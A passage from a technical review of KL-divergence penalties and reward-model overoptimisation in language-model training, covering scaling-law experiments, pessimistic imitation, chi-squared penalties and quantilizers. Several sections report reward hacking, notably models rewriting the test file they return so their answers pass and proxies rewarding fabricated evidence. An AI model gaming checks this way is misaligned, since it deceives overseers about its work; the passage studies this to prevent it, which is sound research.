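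It is harder to show that the agent moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in suitable training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. They infer that the agent diverges from the source of the data by more than 10 nats. But that threshold applies to a policy that always falls silent. If the 10-nat agent fell silent in half its episodes, silence alone would imply a divergence of more than 10 nats only if such conversations were rarer than about one in two billion. Web text also contains broken transcripts and empty templates, which may make such conversations more common. The inference may be right, but Cohen and colleagues did not measure the divergence.

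The experiment supports the part of the theory about simple behaviour. Mixtral assigned silence enough probability that a small KL budget could make it the norm. The experiment did not test whether high-reward policies are simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues say, because this particular reward happens to favour silence, which is simple.

### Paying once for a lasting change

The agents used a large share of their KL budgets on the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added little KL divergence. Like the damper without a spring, a reference policy that continues whatever pattern it finds in the text doesn't pull the agent back to its earlier behavior.

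Many engineers report the average divergence per token, which hides a one-time divergence of this kind. In the earlier example of a switch to X, the total divergence is 6.9 nats however long the policy continues. The average is 0.069 nats per token over a hundred tokens and 0.0007 over ten thousand. The longer run therefore looks a hundred times closer to the reference, although the policy does X at every step in both runs.

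Cohen and colleagues tested whether the average divergence per token determined behaviour by retraining the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets. If it did, halving the average should have made the teacher's replies more like Mixtral's. Instead, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20 nats, even though the 20-nat agent now averaged 0.039 nats per token, the same as the 10-nat agent in the shorter episodes. They advise practitioners to think in terms of total divergence.

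A fixed penalty per nat also becomes less effective as conversations get longer. If the switch to X adds 0.01 units of reward per token and β is 1, the gain exceeds the penalty of 6.9 after about 690 tokens, and the switch becomes worthwhile. A cap on total KL divergence does not loosen in this way, but useful changes also count toward it, and a long task may need many of them.

### An imitator that defers when unsure

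In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter expects that a KL penalty towards the true policy would work as intended, but accepts that nobody can implement it. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had designed for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It was meant to learn on the job, in an environment that never restarts, without causing disasters that the person it imitates would have avoided.

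The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every more plausible hypothesis. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and the imitator hands the decision to the person with the remaining probability.

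Suppose two equally plausible hypotheses disagree about whether an assistant would ever delete a file:

| | Leave the file | Rename it | Delete it | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Second hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.1 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the first hypothesis is true, the Bayesian average still assigns deletion a 10% probability, which an optimiser could amplify, while the pessimistic imitator assigns it zero.

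Its guarantee follows from the minimum. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Every log ratio against the imitator is then at least as large as the same ratio against the person, so

KL(policy‖imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖person).

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person, and anything the person would never do stays impossible. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The probability that the true hypothesis ever drops out of the set is at most α divided by that hypothesis's prior weight, so setting α to a hundredth of that weight keeps the risk to at most 1%.

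The optimised policy must also be able to defer. If the leading hypotheses disagree completely, the imitator gives every action zero probability, so any policy that acted would have infinite divergence from it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubes of the deferral probabilities over all time is finite. Deferrals therefore become rare, though they need not stop. A deferral probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 2,000 deferrals in the first million steps.

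They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it deferred 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's limit on deferrals is far too loose to predict so few, since it exceeds 10⁴² with α = 10⁻¹⁴.

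The method cannot yet be applied to larger problems such as language models, because nobody knows a tractable way to approximate it. At the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues still presented it as a theoretical alternative. An ensemble of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it might omit a hypothesis that matters. The guarantee also assumes that the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, which is seldom realistic. The choice of α depends on the prior weight of that description, which designers do not know. If α is too large, the set may exclude the true description, but a smaller α admits more hypotheses and causes more deferrals.

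Even a perfect version would only tie the policy to the person. If the people it imitates sometimes exploit faulty tests, the policy can too. The tie may also rule out good strategies that no person would have tried. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) applies pessimism to an agent that pursues reward under a mentor's supervision. The agent's main advantage over imitation would be that it could outperform the mentor. The paper proves this in a toy case and argues informally that it should happen more widely.

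Another approach is to make the reward model pessimistic, so that it errs on the low side. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares PPO training with and without a KL penalty. The penalty made the policy perform much better with an ordinary reward model, but worse with the pessimistic one. A policy trained without the penalty does not need a safe reference, but its safety depends entirely on whether the reward model gives low scores to the bad answers that training finds.

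## What experiments show about divergence and overoptimisation

The limits on exploited error give the worst case at a given divergence. Measuring how much true reward a language model loses in practice takes experiments, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of every training run.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model, treating the gold score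 as the true reward V.

This design detects only differences between the proxy and the gold model. If both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiments leave out is the gap between the labels and what people want.

### Best-of-n and its divergence

The experiments used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. PPO samples answers, predicts each one's reward with a second network called a value model, and makes answers more likely if their reward exceeds the prediction. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

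We can calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model without examining the model. Let q be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than a given answer.

1. Under the reference, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

2. The winner of n draws ranks below q only if all n draws do, which has probability qⁿ. The winner's density at q is therefore nqⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

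3. The divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln q for the winner. The average of ln q is −1/n, so the result is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. With ties, the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. For example, a model with only two possible answers, both equally likely, can diverge by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100.

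Best-of-n also uses its nats efficiently. For a normally distributed proxy with a standard deviation of one, no policy can gain more than √(2K) at a divergence of K, and best-of-n comes within a tenth of that:

| n | Divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | Most that any policy could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
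| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

### The fitted curves

As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score starts at zero:

best-of-n: V = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(a − b ln d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They doubt that the second formula holds for very small divergences, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

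Under the formulas, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. If the formulas hold that far, a designer who overshoots the best divergence by a factor of two still keeps most of the gain under either method.

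Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. They attribute the b term mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves answers out of the range where the proxy is accurate. The proxy's own score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and a to the optimizer's curse.

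Subtracting the best-of-n formula from such a straight line gives an exploited error with one term in √K and another in K. If the error is sub-Gaussian, the exploited error is at most σ√(2K), which the term in K would eventually exceed. So either the errors have somewhat heavier tails or the fitted curve must become inaccurate at large enough K.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. On a single question, the gold score can rise and fall sharply as the number of samples grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among ten samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred samples, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

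### Divergence as a yardstick

Within a single optimisation method, divergence predicts overoptimisation well. Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

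Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. In their experiments, PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although PPO's gold score peaked somewhat higher. A policy can diverge a lot through changes that affect neither score, or very little through a small change that affects both.

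Even within a single method, the curves do not show that divergence causes the fall. In the PPO runs without a penalty, divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, was roughly proportional to the number of steps. Plotting gold score against d is therefore close to plotting it against training time, and any other quantity that grew steadily during a run would give a similar curve.

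The distance from the answers on which the reward model was trained may matter more. Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict the effect of collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model k times during optimisation. If a and b stay the same in every round, and the distances add up, the final gold score at a total distance d is higher by bd ln k. Four rounds would then allow four times the peak gain at sixteen times the divergence. They did not test this prediction, and they note that it must fail once the rounds become short enough. But if it is even roughly right, the same measured divergence can accompany very different amounts of damage.

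### The penalty as a cause

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in a separate set of runs, in which the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. A larger penalty made the run level off at a smaller divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers compare the penalty's effect to early stopping, which means ending training before the gold score falls.

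The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as the theory predicts. The tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence, so a run that approaches it gets more proxy reward per nat. The theory does not imply that true reward per nat will also rise. Since the gold score stayed the same, the penalty increased the exploited error at a given divergence.

This result comes from one experiment, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the model's divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they do not know why.

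If the result holds more widely, the penalty is still of some use, because a penalised run settles at one point and stays there, while early stopping requires someone to notice the right moment. But a designer needs some measure of true reward to choose β, just as they would to choose when to stop. The penalty and early stopping are also unlikely to be fully equivalent. When many answers have the same proxy score, the penalty determines which of them the trained model prefers, as in the example of the faulty tests, and early stopping does not. Early stopping also doesn't add the stability that Shah and colleagues saw in some runs with a small penalty.

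Methods without a separate reward model show the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which learn from the same preference pairs with different loss functions, and tried seven values of β with each. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the data set. This win rate rose and then fell as β decreased and the divergence grew. The formula with ln d fitted the win rate well, though a quadratic in d did about as well.

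With a low β, most runs reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data and then got worse. A designer who sets β too low therefore still has to stop training early. IPO kept the divergence lower at the same β, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no overoptimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well a text's length explained the change in its probability. Length explained more of the change in smaller models and, at every model size, when the divergence was smaller. This statistic measures length's share of the change, not the amount, so a tight KL budget does not necessarily produce longer answers. But it does suggest that when a policy can diverge by only a few nats, a large part of that divergence goes towards the simplest feature that the preferences reward.

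### How the useful budget depends on data

More preference data should make a proxy safe to optimise for longer. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, whatever their size. More data helped after that, but they found no simple law for how much.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers suitable. The designer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and a divergence budget of K nats. Whatever method turns the comparisons into a policy, the gain in true reward over the reference is at most

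σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The bound combines two limits. The limit from K is the familiar σ√(2K), applied to the true reward. The limit from M depends on how many relevant answers the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best of N normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average, so with N at about 2pM, the second limit is about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

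Aouad and colleagues show that a designer can come close to the bound. If the M comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) answers, they give a full ranking of those answers, and the policy can choose the highest-ranked suitable one that its budget allows. The gain then grows like σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound when the data set is large. The same law holds with noisy labels, but the constant is less favourable when the budget is small.

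Beyond K = ln(1 + 2pM), a larger budget cannot raise the ceiling. The table shows how slowly this point moves.

| Comparisons M | Budget limit if p = 1 | Budget limit if p = 0.01 | Highest gain if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 nats | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |

In a large data set, doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats. However, a designer cannot use the formula to choose a budget, because nobody knows p for a real model.

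The theory also only partly explains overoptimisation. In the construction that nearly attains the bound, the proxy is the average true reward of each answer given the data, so its errors average zero under every policy that uses those data. The true reward therefore levels off when the budget is too large, but never falls. It falls only with a worse proxy, such as a network that generalises incorrectly from its comparisons.

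To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The reference policy was a 4-billion-parameter chat model, which generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection. They grouped each prompt's answers into 300 pairs, for a total of up to 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data sets of different sizes. For the evaluation, the reference policy generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the reference policy.

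For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The line in √ln M explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. The results were almost the same when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with a tilted policy, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled answers.

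These figures agree with the 97% to 99% in the abstract, but they come from noise-free labels. When the gold model's preferences were random, as people's might be, a third of the labels changed and the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it gives much weaker evidence for √(ln M) over ln M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and √(ln M) is nearly linear in ln M over that range. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), and slightly better when labels were noisy. Tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies when labels were noise-free. The choice between the two curves makes little difference to a designer deciding whether to collect more data.

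The fits also concern the height of the peak, while the advice about budgets concerns the divergence at which the peak occurs. None of the test prompts or answers appeared in the comparisons, so the proxy had to generalise, and the theory represents generalisation only through p. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, and they list policy training and human preferences among the next things to test.

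### How close PPO and GRPO come to the frontier

Best-of-n and tilting gave nearly the same results in that study, which fits the earlier calculation for a normal reward. That agreement does not settle how policies trained by reinforcement learning behave. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the reference's own answers to estimate the frontier, the highest reward possible at each divergence, and then compared two training algorithms with it.

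The two algorithms were PPO and GRPO. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that GRPO replaces PPO's value model with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr.GRPO leaves out the division.

If rewards are divided by their standard deviation but the KL term is in the loss, outside that division, the penalty per nat in reward units is β times the standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers pass and about 0.1 when 99% pass. The same β is therefore only about a fifth as strong at the higher pass rate, when the policy may already be exploiting the checker.

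Monteiro Paes and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, had to respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful output. In the second, Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model, summarised Reddit posts. They tried 13 settings of each algorithm on the first task and 15 on the second. The table gives the largest reward gain over the range of divergences that the estimated frontier covered.

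| | Safe answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |

The main comparison leaves out the best PPO run on summaries because it was too noisy. The run used instead gained 0.187, less than half of the estimated maximum. PPO was also sensitive to its settings. On the safety task, its 13 runs gained between 0.92 and 2.08, while all the GRPO runs gained at least 1.89.

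At the highest divergences, best-of-n agrees with the estimated frontier partly because of how the frontier was estimated, so the agreement is stronger evidence at lower divergences. The estimate used 10,000 answers per prompt, and a policy that only reweights 10,000 answers cannot diverge from equal weights by more than ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats. The estimated frontier for safe answers ends at 9.14 nats, where nearly all the weight is on the best answer in the sample. Best-of-n with n = 10,000 also chooses the best of 10,000 answers.

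Best-of-n also has an advantage because it can generate thousands of answers to a single prompt and choose among them, whereas a trained model has to write a good one at the first attempt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the trained model's shortfall to a structural limitation of current algorithms, but part of it may come from using one network to approximate a separate optimum for every prompt.

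A better optimiser would close the gap, but that would not necessarily benefit anyone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored each policy with the same reward model that had trained it, so their comparison measures how much proxy reward each method gains per nat of KL divergence. It doesn't measure how much proxy error each policy exploits. If the proxy is faulty, a policy on the frontier can exploit more error at 5 nats than a less efficient policy does at the same divergence. Even if 10 nats has proved harmless in PPO runs, it may not be harmless with a method that gains more proxy reward per nat.

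### Varying the penalty where models can cheat

Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed it, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) varied the penalty on a task from *Countdown-Code* (2026) that makes cheating easy to measure. A model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and it is supposed to leave the test unchanged. The proxy reward comes from running the solution against the returned test file, and the true reward comes from running it against the original. The difference between the two rewards is the rate of cheating.

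The starting model had 3 billion parameters and had learned from demonstrations, 10% of which showed cheating. The experimenters then trained it on the proxy reward with β set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. At all three values, it cheated in more than 96% of its answers to the test problems.

This is unsurprising given how small the penalty is. If the starting model cheated one time in ten, as its demonstrations did, always cheating would mean a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01 that lowers the objective by 0.023, while passing the test adds one point. Even if the starting model cheated only one time in a million, the penalty would be 0.14. For the model that cheated one time in ten, β would have to exceed 0.43 before the penalty for always cheating outweighed one point of reward. At that β, the tilted policy could raise the odds of passing only about tenfold, whether honestly or by cheating.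 The experiment therefore shows that penalties of the size it tested do not prevent cheating, but it does not show what a much larger penalty would do.

*Right in the Right Way* offers a different explanation, that KL divergence constrains individual tokens while cheating is a property of the whole answer. This can't be the whole reason, because the expected divergences of the tokens add up to the divergence of the whole answer. Cheating required little divergence because the starting model could already do it.

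The penalty alone doesn't explain the high rate either. Cheating and solving the problem earn the same reward, so the exact optimum would keep the starting model's ratio between them on each problem, as *Wrong the Same Way* proves. A rate above 96% suggests that the starting model rarely solved these problems, or that gradient training favoured the easier of two equally rewarded strategies.

Adding a second network that learned to distinguish the model's files from the demonstrations did reduce cheating, to 1%. The model earned a reward only to the extent that its files also resembled the demonstrations. That run also had a KL penalty, with β = 0.001, so the penalty does not account for the difference. The method depends on the demonstrations being mostly honest.

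Cheating learned on such a small task can carry over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, a 7-billion-parameter coding model exploited the visible tests of HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, 4% of the time before training and 41% afterwards.

*Right in the Right Way* found that, in story writing judged by another language model, raising the penalty coefficient β kept stories closer to human ones but reduced how often the judge preferred them. After ordinary training on the judge's verdicts, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human-written stories. The second network brought the stories closer to human writing than even the largest β tried.

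*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar pattern in summarisation. It varied β for Dr.GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model and compared the runs with a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. A larger β kept the policy's divergence lower but limited how much its summaries could improve. The selective method reached the highest gold score, at a moderate divergence. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty restricting the policy regardless of the direction in which it moves, as in Wahi's example with three outputs.

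## What other measures of departure would limit instead

A policy can make a one-in-a-million action common within a KL budget of a few nats, and no KL budget limits a heavy-tailed error. Designers who want a firmer limit can measure departure differently or change which departures they penalise.

### Squaring the probability ratio

Let w be the ratio π(a)/π0(a), which averages one under the reference. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared distance of w from one:

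χ²(π‖π0) = E₀[(w − 1)²] = E_π[w] − 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of w under the policy, while χ² averages w itself. The exploited error is

E₀[we] − E₀[e] = E₀[(w − 1)(e − E₀[e])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

exploited error ≤ σ_e √χ²,

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the error under the reference.

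The χ² bound requires only a finite variance, whereas a KL bound requires a finite exponential moment. If the probability of an error above x shrinks like 1/x^2.5, as estimated for daily share returns, the χ² bound holds and no KL bound does. The earlier 1/t² example has infinite variance, so it falls just outside the conditions for the χ² bound. Even in that example, the policy that gained 20 points with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats has a χ² of about 100, and raising its threshold does not reduce that figure.

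The χ² bound can also be tight. For the thermostat at β = 1, the tilted policy has a χ² of 0.61 and the error has a standard deviation of 1.2, so the χ² bound is 0.94. The actual exploited error is 0.79, and the KL range bound was 1.55. In the fabricated-evidence example at β = 5, the χ² bound is 0.098, the actual exploited error is 0.093, and the KL range bound was 1.06.

Rare acts add far more to χ² than to KL divergence. If a policy always performs an act that the reference policy performs one time in a million, its KL divergence is 13.8 nats and its χ² is about a million. Limiting χ² to 1 would allow the policy to perform the act at most about one time in a thousand. A χ² of 1 implies a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats, but a KL limit of 0.69 nats would allow the act nearly 7% of the time.

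A χ² penalty also changes the best policy. If the designer maximises E[U] − βχ², the optimal ratio is

w = 1 + (U − E₀[U])/(2β),

as long as this is never negative. The ratio rises in a straight line with the proxy score, instead of exponentially as in the tilted policy. The change in true reward is then exactly Cov₀(U, V)/(2β), so any proxy with a positive covariance improves it.

In the case of fabricated evidence, the smallest β that keeps every ratio nonnegative is 0.055. At that value, the policy gives helpful answers 91% of the time and fabricated ones 9%. The true reward rises from 0.095 to 0.45, whereas the best KL penalty raised it by only 0.0014. But fabricated answers become 91 times as common as before, which a designer may find unacceptable even though the average true reward is higher.

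The χ² limit loosens quickly as outputs get longer, because 1 + χ² multiplies over independent tokens, while KL adds up. A policy with a χ² of 0.01 at each of 1,000 independent tokens diverges by about 5 nats in total, but its χ² for the whole text is about 21,000. The limit is then 145 standard deviations of the error, which is rarely useful. Estimating χ² from samples is also difficult. If the log ratio is roughly normal and the KL divergence is 10 nats, the average of w depends mainly on texts whose log ratio lies 4.5 standard deviations above its mean, and only about four samples in a million are that extreme.

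### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy U r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward V, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, is r > 0. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The thermostat meets both conditions, since r is 0.39 and optimising the proxy lowers the true reward from −1.9 to −4.

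The correlation requirement rules out scores that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as −V, but it still allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in states the reference policy never visits. Earlier definitions were stricter. One required the proxy to stay within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere, and another required it to be equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Rescale U and V to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference. The rescaled proxy is then r times the rescaled true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the inequality above, optimisation can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

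(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) { (gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²)χ²) }.

Laidlaw and colleagues raise this floor by maximising E[U] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_U√(1 − r²). The penalty shrinks as the correlation r rises. In the fabricated-evidence example, where r = 0.27, the resulting policy is helpful 90% of the time and fabricates evidence 10% of the time. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19, and the actual gain is 0.33.

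Designers must know r to set λ, and their estimate can be badly wrong when errors are rare. If they used the earlier sample of 1,000 answers, which happened to contain no fabricated evidence, they would estimate r as one and set the penalty to zero.

### Penalising the states a policy reaches

When a policy acts many times, small changes in its actions can add up to a large change in where it ends up. If the damper in the control example has a very weak spring (θ = 0.001), a constant push of 0.1 adds only 0.005 nats per unit of time, but it eventually holds the damper 100 units from the centre. Without control, the angle's standard deviation is 22.

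Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no form of penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a floor on the true reward in general. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy overweights the cost of insulin, so the optimised policy gives slightly less insulin at each step. Its choices look much like the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore measure departure by how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted.

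Part of this problem comes from averaging the divergence over steps. With a discount factor γ, the KL divergence between two policies' visit frequencies is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the discounted average of their action divergences, which is their discounted total. Limiting that total therefore also limits the divergence in visit frequencies, which is enough to bound the exploitation of light-tailed errors.

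Visit frequencies cannot be calculated directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. When the discriminator is fully trained, its output is the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. They alternate between updating the discriminator and training the policy with PPO on the reward minus the estimated penalty.

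They tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
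| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

For glucose, almost all of the improvement came from measuring departure by visits instead of actions, and on actions χ² did no better than KL. For tomatoes, most of the improvement came from switching to χ². The penalised policies learned useful behaviour, though sometimes much less than was possible. Training directly on the true reward reached −43.4 for glucose, close to the penalised result, but −2.65 for the pandemic, well above the penalised result.

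When a chatbot answers a single prompt, the whole answer counts as one action, so measuring departure by visits or by actions gives the same result. In an RLHF experiment, the χ² penalty reached a true reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty reached 16.81. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27, so it is weak evidence for χ². Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which designers usually cannot do.

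### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train against an imagined adversary. The adversary may choose any true reward that has a given mean, a given variance and a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference. Let g be the policy's gain in U divided by σ_U. The worst true gain, in units of σ_V, is then

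r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

Here χ² measures the whole departure, g² is the part that follows directly from preferring higher proxy scores, and only the rest is penalized. In the fabricated-evidence example, this formula gives the policy from the previous method a guaranteed gain of 0.33 instead of 0.19. This guarantee equals the actual gain because, with only three kinds of answer, the adversary can choose between only two rewards, and the real one is the worse of the two. The policy with the best guarantee fabricates 9% of the time and has a true reward of 0.45.

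In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's and a similar true reward. The worst-case advantage is partly built in, since they trained the policies to maximise worst-case return. They also developed a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time. It did well when they knew the relevant features, but worse when the evaluation used features missing from training.

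Liu and colleagues' most practical finding is that training the discriminator for longer reduced visits to states the reference never reached. The earlier method gave it only a few updates per round, so its estimates were poor and policies still visited those states. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator detected no such states for any policy, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part of the error takes sixteen times as many samples.

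### Capping the ratio

A designer can also cap each output's probability at a fixed multiple of what it was before. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in a paper on "quantilizers" for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, gives an example in its announcement *New paper* (2015) of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores the risk of causing a crash.

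A quantilizer ranks the reference's outputs by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them in the reference's own proportions. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any cost c that is never negative,

E_π[c] = E₀[wc] ≤ E₀[c]/q.

The proof assumes nothing about the tail of the cost except that its average under the reference is finite. It holds whether or not the proxy's errors are related to the cost. If the reference causes a crash once in a million runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is ln 100 = 4.6 nats, and a KL limit of that size alone would allow a crash in up to 38% of runs.

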